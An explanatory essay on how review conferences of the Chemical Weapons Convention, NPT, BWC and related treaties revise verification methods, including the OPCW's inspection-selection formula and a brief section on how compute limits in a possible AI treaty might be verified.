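# Review conferences as the place to revise arms control verification methods, and whether their pace suits AI

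## Three treaties, their review conferences and their ways of checking compliance

A review conference is a regular meeting of all the parties to a treaty to examine how the treaty is working. Many arms control treaties provide for one about every five years. CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), part of a series of conference reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that reviews are needed because negotiators write a treaty to address the concerns of their time, but the treaty has to keep working as science and politics change.

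Methods of checking compliance become outdated, because an inspector's instruments, the list of sites to visit and the rules on what a state must report each date from a particular year. This section examines three treaties to see whether review conferences have updated such methods, and whether their pace would suit an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The treaties are the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). They differ most in who does the checking. The CWC has its own inspectorate, the NPT relies on an agency that predates it, and the BWC has no inspectors.

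### What each treaty bans, and who checks

The CWC entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its parties may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. The treaty has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*; Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives it three organs. Every party sits in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year. An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the work between those meetings. It is a standing body, meaning an organ that works between review conferences. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and carries out verification.

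Those inspectors start from declarations. Each party reports its weapons, its former weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with some legitimate uses but no large-scale commercial production, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in bulk. Parties must also declare "other chemical production facilities", plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but might be able to make weapons agents. By the end of August 2025 the Secretariat had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with weapons and 4,891 in industry, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. All 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that states had declared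 by then had been destroyed. More have turned up since. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in Syria in August 2026. A party that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, though none has ever done so. The suspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection.

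The NPT dates from 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone and must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All the others promise never to acquire any. The treaty set up no organisation of its own. It obliges each state without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has existed since 1957. IAEA safeguards are the declarations, inspections and analysis the agency uses to check that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors count and measure the material, leave seals and cameras on it between visits, and take swabs that a laboratory can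 test for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. A state may also conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. The agency's standing body is its Board of Governors, 35 states that meet several times a year.

The BWC, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with the means to deliver them as weapons. Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that many people call the convention weak because it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding protocol to strengthen it, but the effort stopped in 2001. Instead, the parties submit yearly returns, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-containment laboratories,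 vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. No inspector may visit to check that a return is accurate. A small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva collects the returns and helps to run the meetings. If someone appears to have used a biological weapon, the United Nations Secretary-General can send investigators under a separate mechanism, but that mechanism does not cover secret development or production.

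### How a review conference works

Most of the work of a review conference comes before it opens. *Preparing for Success at the Fifth Review Conference* (Ghionis, Kelle and Garzón Maceda, United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2023) describes the preparations for the five-day CWC conference of May 2023. The Executive Council set up a working group open to all parties fourteen months ahead. The group met at least 11 times between June and December 2022 to discuss verification, governance, international cooperation and other subjects in turn, then spent the first months of 2023 on its chair's draft report. Its officers had no mandate to bring about agreement, but their report could show where delegations stood and possibly offer some wording to start from.

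Two expert papers contribute to the same process. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 specialists independent of the national delegations, surveys five years of relevant science and makes recommendations, and the Director-General replies to them. The Secretariat writes its own account of how the convention has operated since the last review. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin, that account was 108 pages long for the 2008 conference, and the working group met 23 times. Governments also submit papers. Ghionis and colleagues count 29 at the first CWC review conference in 2003 and 107 at the fourth in 2018.

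The conference is legally a special session of the OPCW's annual Conference, and its routine is similar. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) records that the chair of the previous annual session opened the meeting. Delegates elect a chair, adopt the agenda and hear the Director-General. Governments then read out national statements in a general debate. All the parties negotiate in the Committee of the Whole, which drafts the outcome text while the plenary continues. The committee usually starts from the working group's report and takes in amendments from states as they arrive, which can slow the process. In 2018 its chair appointed eight facilitators to hold informal consultations on the hardest subjects. The committee then reports to the plenary, which decides whether to adopt the draft.

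A review conference aims to adopt a final document, which is an agreed text on substance. By custom, it does so by consensus, meaning that no party objects. A purely procedural report does not count as a final document, and neither does a text that a chair issues on his or her own responsibility. In 2003 the CWC parties approved a short political declaration and a longer text, the OPCW's *Review Document* (2003), which has numbered paragraphs arranged by agenda item. Their 2018 conference ended with a text issued on the chair's own responsibility.

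The NPT's parties follow much the same sequence at greater length. A preparatory committee normally meets in each of the three years before a conference, which lasts about four weeks. The conference has main committees for disarmament, for non-proliferation and safeguards, and for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The president then tries to combine the committees' work into one text. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reported that this text had been cut to eight pages by the time the president announced in May 2026 that the parties could not reach consensus. The conference adopted reports and the technical arrangements for the next cycle, but no final document.

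The parties to the BWC met for three weeks in late 2022, after a year of preparatory meetings, according to a United States government statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. They adopted by consensus a final document that created a working group on strengthening the convention. Compliance and verification are among the group's seven topics, and it must report to the next review conference.

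### The calendar

All three treaties have review conferences about every five years, but the conferences are scheduled differently. Article VIII of the CWC required reviews within a year of the treaty's fifth and tenth anniversaries, which were held in 2003 and 2008, and then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise. The NPT required one conference five years after entry into force and left later ones to the parties, who decided in 1995 to hold one every five years. The BWC also required only a first conference, and each conference since has arranged the next.

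| Treaty | In force | First review conference | Latest review conference | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 1997 | 2003 | Fifth, May 2023 (one week) | 2028 |
| NPT | 1970 | 1975 | Eleventh, April–May 2026 (four weeks) | 2031 |
| BWC | 1975 | 1980 | Ninth, November–December 2022 (three weeks) | 2027, exact dates still open in August 2026 |

The conferences are less evenly spaced than they look in the table. The Covid-19 pandemic delayed both the 2020 NPT conference and the 2021 BWC conference until 2022. The NPT parties met again in 2026, after only four years, and have set the next conference for the usual five years later.

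A review interval is the time between two scheduled occasions on which a rule or method can change. It is about five years for changes that only a review conference can make, and much shorter for those that a standing body or an annual meeting can make.

### Four levels of a verification method

People use "verification method" for both a treaty article and a model of detector. These change in different ways, so it helps to separate four levels.

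**Legal authority** is the right to request information and inspect sites. Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state. These declarations give inspectors something to compare a site with. Similarly, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires a state to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. An Additional Protocol widens the IAEA's authority.

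**Procedures** govern how inspectors use that right: how much notice they give, where they enter the country, which records they may see. For a routine chemical inspection the state must already have told the Secretariat which points of entry inspectors may use, and only inspectors designated in advance may come. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative events, in which the team confirms the contents of a declaration and does not set out to investigate. In the nuclear case the central procedure is a form of bookkeeping. A plant periodically closes its books and takes a physical inventory, and inspectors compare the two:

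material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books show 550 kg. If the year-end count is 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

**Techniques** are the physical and analytical methods inspectors use. At the fuel plant, they weigh containers and use radiation detectors to measure how enriched the uranium is. At a chemical plant, they may take and analyse samples, though for a long time they seldom did. In a statement to the Executive Council, the OPCW (2009) listed 40 industry inspections since the Council's previous session, 25 of them at other chemical production facilities, and mentioned sampling and analysis at just one, a Schedule 2 plant. Inspectors can also send samples to a network of designated laboratories outside the country, which must keep passing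 the OPCW's proficiency tests to remain in it.

**Evaluation of findings** turns results into a judgment about compliance, such as whether the missing 2 kg are within the error of the scales or were taken. The IAEA's staff weigh such figures with everything else they know about a state, and the Board of Governors may then find that the state has broken its agreement, as it has done with Iran. In January 2016 the OPCW's Secretariat verified that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared were gone. But it could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete, and it now holds that the former government was hiding part of its programme throughout. The inspectors' observations about the declared stock were sound, but a conclusion about the whole country required other evidence.

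One level can change without the others. A better detector does not require a new treaty article, but a new right of access is of little use until someone writes the procedure for exercising it.

### What verifying an AI agreement would mean

No treaty yet obliges states to open their AI facilities to foreign inspectors. Under such a treaty, inspectors would check claims about chips, data centres and training runs. Chips are the specialised processors on which developers train and run large AI models, and inspectors would check how many a state or company holds, of what type, and where. For data centres, the buildings that house those chips, they would check whether every site has been declared and what work the machines at the declared sites are doing. For training runs, the long computations that produce a model, they would check how large a run was and whether the developer kept to the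 agreed limits.

The three are connected by arithmetic. Many proposed rules apply above a compute threshold, an amount of computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. The computation in a training run is roughly

C = N × P × u × t

where N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, u the fraction of that speed which the run achieves in practice, and t the running time in seconds. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of it for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The run comes to about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who could confirm only the number of chips, their type and the dates could still set u to 1 and conclude that the run cannot have exceeded 2.6 × 10^25.

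The same four levels would apply to an AI treaty. The treaty would have to give someone the right to demand a list of data centres, and a procedure would set how much notice an inspection team must give before visiting one. The techniques might include counting chips, reading power meters or examining the logs of a training run. Someone would then have to judge whether a gap between declared and observed computation came from a clerical error or a hidden training run.

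## Reviewing, deciding and amending: what a conference has the power to change

The parties to a treaty can meet for a month and agree on a long text without changing any of the treaty's rules. The legal act they perform determines what inspectors may do afterwards. Five acts matter for verification: reviewing how a treaty operates, recording a shared understanding of it, taking a decision that binds an organisation, changing a technical annex, and amending the treaty. Each needs the consent of different states, and the result can become binding anywhere from immediately to several years later.

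### From comment to amendment

When parties review a treaty, they examine its record and comment on it. Delegations can fight hard over the wording of those comments. *The CWC After Its First Review Conference* (Kelle, 2003) reports that the United States wanted that conference to "encourage" states with chemical weapons to look into bilateral verification agreements. The parties could agree only to "note" that such states may do so, though neither verb would have obliged anyone to act.

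A shared understanding has some legal weight because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, restates this rule in a text filed with ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The Commission discusses decisions of a conference of states parties as one way such an agreement can arise in the United Nations' *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-sixth session*.

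The BWC's parties have used this route to keep their ban up to date with biology. In 2006 their Sixth Review Conference declared that the convention covers natural and artificial agents "regardless of their origin and method of production", as quoted in a later United Nations conference paper. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, therefore covers synthetic organisms, and no parliament had to ratify anything. But an understanding can only clarify what the parties have already promised, so it cannot add a right of inspection that the treaty lacks.

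A conference can bind an organisation only if the treaty has one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the OPCW, and under Article VIII its Conference of the States Parties may issue guidelines to the Executive Council and the Secretariat, and the Council must follow them. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking agreement, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Conference can also meet between annual sessions. If a third of the members support a request for a special session, it must normally open within 30 days.

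On 27 June 2018 a special session used the voting rule to make the Secretariat responsible for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission there could establish only whether someone had used them. According to slides on OMC's website, the vote was 82 out of 106, above the 71 needed for two thirds. Of the four levels of a verification method, the decision changed the evaluation of findings but not the inspectors' rights of access.

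Russia and others objected that the Conference had used a vote to add a power to the treaty, which only an amendment could do. The objection had some basis, since no article explicitly assigns this task to the Secretariat. But Article VIII also lets the Conference decide any matter related to the convention that a party raises, and instructs it to take the measures necessary to ensure compliance. That wording is broad enough to make the majority's reading reasonable. The Secretariat formed an investigation team and went ahead despite the objections. *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes high levels of stress within the OPCW as the dispute continued through 2019.

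### Changing the annexes

The CWC's annexes contain most of the numbers that inspectors work with. Part IX of the Verification Annex, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires at least 120 hours' notice for an inspection at one of the "other chemical production facilities" and limits the inspection to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A country's yearly inspections under Part IX and the Schedule 3 rules combined are capped at three plus 5 per cent of its declared plant sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 can receive up to 20.

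According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annexes that set these numbers are as binding as the articles, so a review conference cannot change the 24-hour limit merely by agreeing that inspectors need longer. But the negotiators made the annexes easier to change than the rest of the treaty.

The procedure is in *Article XV*. It applies to proposals "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature", and to every change in the lists of chemicals. The Director-General has 60 days to assess what a proposal would do. The Executive Council must issue its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within another 90 days, the change stands without a vote. It then binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council or the Conference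 sets another period. When everyone takes the full time allowed, the whole process lasts about a year:

90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

If any party objects, the proposal goes to the Conference at its next session as a matter of substance, so two thirds of those voting can approve it. A state that votes against a change can therefore be bound by it half a year later. This shortcut does not cover the rules on challenge inspections or certain rules on confidentiality, which require a full amendment to change.

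The best test so far came after people were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a nerve agent that the CWC's schedules did not list. The decision reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1 on 16 October. Russia also made a proposal. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected to one of the two proposals and Burundi to the other on 9 April 2019, which sent both to the Conference. Russia then circulated changes to its own text, and the mood improved.

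The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Director-General reminded the parties that none of them had to ratify the result (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). He notified them on 10 December, and OPCW (2019) gave 7 June 2020 as the date of entry into force, 600 days after the first proposal. From that date, Schedule 1 obligations, including declarations and inspections, also applied to the new chemicals.

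The OPCW's printed text lists only two other changes made in this way, one in 1999 on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals and one in 2005 on converting former weapons factories. The parties made none of the three changes at a review conference.

### Amending the treaties

Amendment is the only way to rewrite an article, and it is hard under all three treaties. A proposed CWC amendment goes to an Amendment Conference, which meets only if a third of the parties (65 of the present 193) ask for it. Adoption takes a majority of all parties, at least 97, and a single vote against blocks it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify, so a delay in one parliament can hold the amendment up indefinitely. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or did not attend, 30 days after the last of these ratifications.

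The NPT's drafters distributed vetoes differently. Under Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. The same combination of states must ratify it. Since the Board has 35 seats and nearly all its members belong to the NPT, some thirty governments can each block a change. Even then, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

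Article XI of the BWC is more lenient. An amendment takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, though again only for those parties. If the BWC's parties used Article XI to create an inspectorate, just over half of them could establish it, but the inspectors would have no right to enter any country that had not accepted the amendment. Under the CWC's rule, a new inspection right would apply in every member state or not take effect at all. No one has yet amended any of the three treaties.

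| Act | Whose consent it needs | When it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing operation | By custom, everyone present | Never; the text is commentary |
| Recording an understanding | The parties, agreeing in substance | On adoption, as a guide to what the treaty means |
| Deciding within an organisation (CWC) | Consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | On adoption or a date the decision sets; it binds the organisation |
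| Changing a technical annex (CWC) | No objection to the Council's recommendation or, failing that, a Conference decision | Normally 180 days after notification, for all parties |
| Amending the treaty | A majority of all parties, with vetoes under the CWC and NPT | After ratification or acceptance; for all parties (CWC) or only those that accept (NPT, BWC) |

### What each review conference can do

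A CWC review conference is a session of the OPCW's Conference, so it has all of that body's powers over the Council and the inspectors and can take votes. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2003) shows the delegates following the Conference's ordinary rules of procedure and taking numbered decisions, though only on housekeeping, such as admitting Angola and Libya as observers. The OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties (Article VIII(B))* (2015) cites at least one decision of the 2013 review conference among the organisation's legal texts.

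On a plain reading of Article XV, a review conference could even approve a change to an annex, because a disputed proposal goes to "the Conference at its next session" and the article makes no exception for review sessions. However, only an Amendment Conference may consider amendments.

The CWC also gave its first review conference a task that has no counterpart in the NPT or the BWC. Paragraph 26 of Part IX required the parties to re-examine the rules for other chemical production facilities, as part of a comprehensive review of verification in the chemical industry, "on the basis of the experience gained". The negotiators had reason to want this review, because inspections at these plants were due to begin only in the treaty's fourth year in force. Kelle counts about 100 plants inspected by the end of 2002, out of almost 4,000 open to inspection.

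Yet the paragraph ends with an instruction that the Conference "make recommendations". It set a date and a subject for the review but gave the Conference no new power to change the rules, so a new cap on inspections would still have had to go through Article XV. In 2003 the parties put the task on their agenda and handed much of the follow-up to the Executive Council.

An NPT review conference has no authority over the IAEA's inspectors. Article III requires safeguards, but states negotiate the safeguards agreements with the IAEA. An inspector's rights in Brazil, for example, come from an agreement to which the review conference is not a party. The IAEA has its own Statute, membership and Board, and no clause in the NPT lets its parties instruct the agency. The parties may jointly record how they understand Article III or urge the IAEA to adopt a method. To change the method, the same governments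 have to act again in Vienna, as members of the Board or as parties to their own safeguards agreements.

The review clauses also differ in what they require the parties to consider. Article VIII of the CWC and Article XII of the BWC both require a review to take account of new science and technology. Article VIII of the NPT requires only a review of whether the parties are realising the treaty's purposes and provisions. The BWC's requirement is of limited use for verification, however, because its parties have no inspectorate to direct and no technical annex to update. The measures they have agreed at review conferences, such as yearly information returns, rest on political commitment.

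### Three conferences that led to binding change

Three conferences of the mid-1990s seem to contradict all this, because each produced something that bound states.

In 1995 the parties to the NPT made the treaty permanent. Their conference had to review the treaty under Article VIII and decide on its extension under Article X, as the report reproduced by vLex shows. The 1968 text required a conference to choose, twenty-five years after entry into force, between an indefinite extension and one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties would decide, so every state that joined had agreed in advance to accept the majority's choice. On 11 May 1995 the parties adopted the extension without a vote, and no parliament had to ratify it. The decision, as reproduced by America's Best History, made the treaty indefinite "as a majority exists" for that outcome, which spared reluctant states from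 having to declare their support.

The same conference failed to agree on a final declaration from its review of the treaty. It did adopt two further decisions, one on strengthening the review process and one on principles for disarmament and non-proliferation. No clause like Article X gave either decision legal force, and both are political commitments. Some states without nuclear weapons have argued ever since that they accepted the extension in return for those promises. That is a fair account of the bargain, but the operative sentence on extension contains no condition. The parties could use Article X only to settle how long the treaty would last. A majority could not have used it to tighten inspections, and it had no further use once the treaty became permanent.

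The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, comes closest to giving a review conference the power to write law. Its Article 8 allows a review conference to consider amendments and new protocols. At the first review conference, the parties adopted a protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995 banning lasers designed to blind people. They could not agree on landmines there, so they reconvened in Geneva and adopted a stricter mines protocol on 3 May 1996. That protocol included a technical standard requiring anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector as strong a signal as eight grams of iron.

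A conference's adoption of a protocol did not by itself bind any state. Each protocol entered into force six months after 20 states had consented to it, and it binds only states that have consented. The laser protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998 and the mines protocol on 3 December 1998, each more than two and a half years after adoption. The mines protocol also requires its parties to report every year and to hold an annual conference, which is a faster procedure than the one used to adopt the protocol, but it does not provide for inspectors.

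The case closest to verification is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, which limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set tighter limits for the "flanks" in the north and south, and Russia was exceeding them. Article XXI provides for a conference to review the treaty's operation, and the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, cites that article as the basis for the meeting in Vienna from 15 to 31 May 1996. Thirty states agreed to new rules at that meeting.

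Under the bargain described in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996), the parties shrank the flank area, froze Russia's forces there and gave Russia three more years, until 31 May 1999, to cut its tanks from 1,897 to 1,800, its armoured vehicles from 4,397 to 3,700 and its artillery pieces from 2,422 to 2,400. In return, Russia agreed to report more often on its forces in the original flank area and to accept up to ten additional inspections a year. The review conference seems to have changed both the limits and the means of verifying them.

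The flank agreement was annexed to the conference's final document, but it could enter into force only once all thirty parties had separately confirmed that they accepted it. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Treaty Document 105-5* shows that the American president submitted it to the Senate like any other treaty. By then, the parties had extended its provisional application to 15 May 1997 to allow more time. Georgia's parliament acted on 13 May, according to the declarations collected by Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website. The American Senate passed its resolution on 14 May, and the agreement entered into force the next day, according to the reprint in *Flank Document Agreement to the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (1997).

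Securing consent also required side statements. In Overheid.nl's *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1997), the chairman assures states that no one will use certain provisions on temporary deployment in Azerbaijan, and Russia reserves the right to use other flexibilities in the treaty if it does not get the promised ones by May 1999. The conference gave the thirty governments a deadline and a place to negotiate, which may be why they settled when they did. The same text would have been equally binding if they had signed it at another meeting and approved it at home.

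## Requesting changes from other bodies: the chemical weapons conferences

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can use a review conference to instruct the Executive Council and the Secretariat, by vote if necessary, but they have hardly used this power on verification. In the final documents of 2003, 2008 and 2013, they mostly described weaknesses in the existing methods and asked other bodies to deal with them. Political disputes prevented a final document in 2018 and 2023, so those conferences produced no agreed requests.

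### The requests of 2003

The first review conference opened in April 2003, six years after inspectors started work. In the OPCW review document, the parties concluded that the verification system met the convention's requirements, but noted that the organisation had not finished several procedures and guidelines that the convention requires. For example, inspectors had already visited all the Schedule 1 facilities, but the organisation had no approved guidelines on the number, length and timing of inspections there. The parties asked the Council to prepare these guidelines "as early as possible".

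Most of the other requests were equally vague about time. *Where to from Here?*, an editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin of June 2003, lists more than 35 requests and recommendations that needed specific action from the Council or the Secretariat, with a time frame for each. About half concern declarations and inspections. For most items, the time frame is either "None" or a phrase such as "expeditiously". Only a handful specify a year or a meeting. For example, the parties wanted a recommendation on exports of Schedule 3 chemicals by the next annual session, a deadline the editors thought too optimistic.

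One of the requests with a target date was about monitoring the destruction of weapons, because the existing method was about to become too expensive. The United States and Russia were going to open more and larger destruction plants, and Kelle reports the Director-General's warning that the organisation had to review how it monitored them if verification was to stay "sustainable and affordable". The parties agreed that using fewer inspectors at these plants would save the most. They left the Secretariat, the Council and the states that owned the weapons to work out how to do this, aiming to start in 2004.

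The parties also asked the Director-General to look further into letting states submit declarations electronically. They asked the Council to agree on which former weapons laboratories states must declare, and to study a proposal to exempt very small transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals from notification. They also asked it to consider how inspectors could best meet the convention's requirements on sampling and analysis, but inspectors still seldom took samples in 2009.

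The process for handling scientific advice was particularly long. The parties asked the Council to study the Scientific Advisory Board's findings and the Director-General's recommendations on them, with help from the Secretariat and board members, and to prepare recommendations for the Conference. The same governments would then consider, at an annual session, advice they had already received at the review conference.

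The parties disagreed about challenge inspections. Malaysia, speaking for China and the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of mostly developing countries), called these inspections a last resort, to follow consultation. Britain insisted that a state could request one at any time. The agreed text accommodates both positions by preserving the right to request an inspection and saying that states should "whenever possible" first try to clear up their concerns by talking to each other. The parties sent the remaining disputes back to the Council.

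The editorial attributes this modest result partly to delegations not discussing the draft text until January 2003. Kelle is less forgiving, arguing that after the long run of studies and workshops before the conference, nobody could claim that the issues had lacked research.

Passing technical work to another body still has some merit. A conference of more than a hundred delegations that meets for two weeks is a poor place to design an inspection schedule. The Council meets several times a year and can ask the inspectors for advice. The arrangement's success depends on what the Council and the Secretariat do with the requests. The selection of chemical plants for inspection is a good case to follow because the documents cover twenty years of it.

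### Choosing which plants to inspect

Inspectors began visiting "other chemical production facilities" in May 2000 and had completed 97 inspections by the end of 2002. Fifty-eight states had declared almost 4,000 such sites, and at that rate inspectors would have needed more than a century to visit each one once. How the Secretariat chose which sites to inspect therefore mattered a great deal.

The Secretariat argued that some of these plants were highly relevant to the convention. They made chemicals structurally related to those in Schedule 1, and some combined this chemistry with flexible equipment built to contain dangerous substances. Pakistan objected that more attention to plants making "relatively harmless" chemicals should not come at the expense of the scheduled chemicals. India wanted inspections to rely only on information in states' declarations. Kelle reads both positions as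 attempts to limit the flexibility of industry inspections.

Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex requires the Secretariat to select sites at random, "through appropriate mechanisms", and to weight the selection by three factors: a fair geographical spread, the information available to the Secretariat, and proposals from states. It does not specify how to use the proposals, which leaves room for this dispute because the parties still had to agree on that.

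In 2003, they acknowledged that the existing selection formula did not use all the factors and needed improvement. They called for full use of the treaty's selection mechanism and for "early agreement" on how to take states' proposals into account. They also wanted more inspections at these plants and a review of how inspectors conducted them. They asked the Council to work with the Secretariat to prepare recommendations "at an early date".

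#### The Director-General acts alone

The consultations that followed produced no agreement. A leaked American diplomatic cable of May 2007, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, says three years of fruitless talks had shown that "diplomats are hopeless at mathematics". The United States therefore asked the Director-General to have the Secretariat improve the selection method on its own.

On 25 May 2007 the Secretariat issued a new selection method on the Director-General's initiative, and used it for inspections from 2008 to 2011. According to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), he told the Council in September 2007 that the method was an interim measure until the parties agreed on a definitive one. He needed no amendment or vote, because the annex already makes the Secretariat responsible for random selection. But only the states could agree on how to count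 their own proposals, and they had not, so the method left that factor out.

Another cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, from November 2007, records that Cuba raised concerns about the selection criteria on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. Governments also often expressed dissatisfaction with the method in their national speeches. The second review conference, five months later, might have been an opportunity to replace the interim method with an agreed one.

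In April 2008 the parties only noted that it was desirable to direct these inspections towards plants more relevant to the convention. They had said much the same about risk in 2003. The Council repeated the point in February and April 2010, then appointed two ambassadors to lead new consultations. In June 2011 the ambassadors recommended that the Director-General modify the method without asking states to declare more information. He announced the revision on 8 September 2011, for inspections from January 2012.

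His note cites the 2008 text as background, so the second review conference may have helped by giving him agreed language to point to. It is hard to credit the conference with more, because the first revision came before it and the second came more than three years after it, following separate work in the Council.

#### How the method works

The Secretariat begins by giving each plant site a relevance score, known since 2011 as A15. Five factors go into it:

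- the number of relevant chemical plants on the site;
- the site's production range, with the highest weight for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year;
- whether any plant makes compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons, which raises the weight from 1 to 7;
- the type of product, weighted 1, 3 or 7;
- the time since the last inspection, with a weight of 0.2 after two years and 1 after ten.

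The 2011 revision changed only the weights for product types. The Secretariat reset them using inspectors' findings at plants. This was a sensible way to improve the score, and it required no negotiation.

The other innovation was to sort sites into pools. The Secretariat divides each country's uninspected sites into three equal groups by score. The highest-scoring third from every country goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest third into pool C. After setting aside some inspections for repeat visits, the Secretariat planned to take 85 per cent of the remaining inspections from pool A, 10 per cent from pool B and 5 per cent from pool C. The lower pools still get a few inspections so that no operator can assume its plant will not be inspected.

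Within each pool, countries receive points in two ways. If a country has n sites in the pool, and S is the sum of their relevance scores, then:

geographical points = 1 + √n / 2

technical points = 1 + √S / 2

The Secretariat converts each of a country's two sets of points into a share of the total for all countries, then averages the two shares to get the country's chance of selection in a given draw.

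Suppose a pool contains two countries, one with 4 sites and one with 400, and every site scores 25. The small country gets 2 geographical points to the large country's 11, and 6 technical points to its 51. The small country's shares are about 15 and 11 per cent, so it has a 13 per cent chance in each draw, although it has only 1 per cent of the sites. Each of its sites is about fifteen times as likely to be selected as a site in the large country.

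That imbalance results from taking square roots. A country with a larger chemical industry still receives more inspections, but the number rises much more slowly than the industry's size. Governments could describe this as equitable geographical distribution, which is one of the treaty's criteria, or as sending inspectors to places where there is less to find. Choosing between these descriptions is a political decision, which probably explains why the consultations were so difficult.

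After selecting a country, the method selects a site by dividing the geographical half of the probability equally among that country's sites in the pool and the technical half in proportion to their scores. The treaty's yearly cap on inspections in each country still applies, so any inspections drawn above the cap go to other countries.

#### Whether it worked

The Council asked for annual reports on the new method, and on 7 October 2011 it approved policy guidelines for the geographical spread of inspections. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) assesses the plan for 2022, based on 162 inspections. Of the 79 states with inspectable industrial facilities, 42 (53 per cent) were due to receive at least one inspection, above the guidelines' minimum of half but below the preferred 60 per cent.

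The method also achieved some of the targeting that the parties had wanted. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22 per cent of those open to inspection in 2022 but accounted for 40 per cent of the planned inspections. In 2011, however, the Secretariat had expected the share of inspections at these sites to be 54 per cent, based on that year's declarations and an assumed 127 inspections.

Most of the targeting comes from the division into pools. Once a site is in a pool, its score makes little difference to its chance of inspection. Sites scoring below 10 made up 14 per cent of pool A in 2022 but 25 per cent of the inspections drawn from it. The square roots are a likely cause, since a country with a few low-scoring plants has its top third in pool A and receives more than a proportional share of the draws.

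A 2019 adjustment dealt with two complaints. Some states disliked inspectors returning to the same plant too soon, and the number of countries receiving inspections had been falling since 2016. Repeat visits became less frequent, and the number of countries with planned inspections rose to 46 in 2020. The Secretariat seems to have made this change under the existing interim method. No review conference had asked for it, because the fourth had ended in 2018 without an agreed text.

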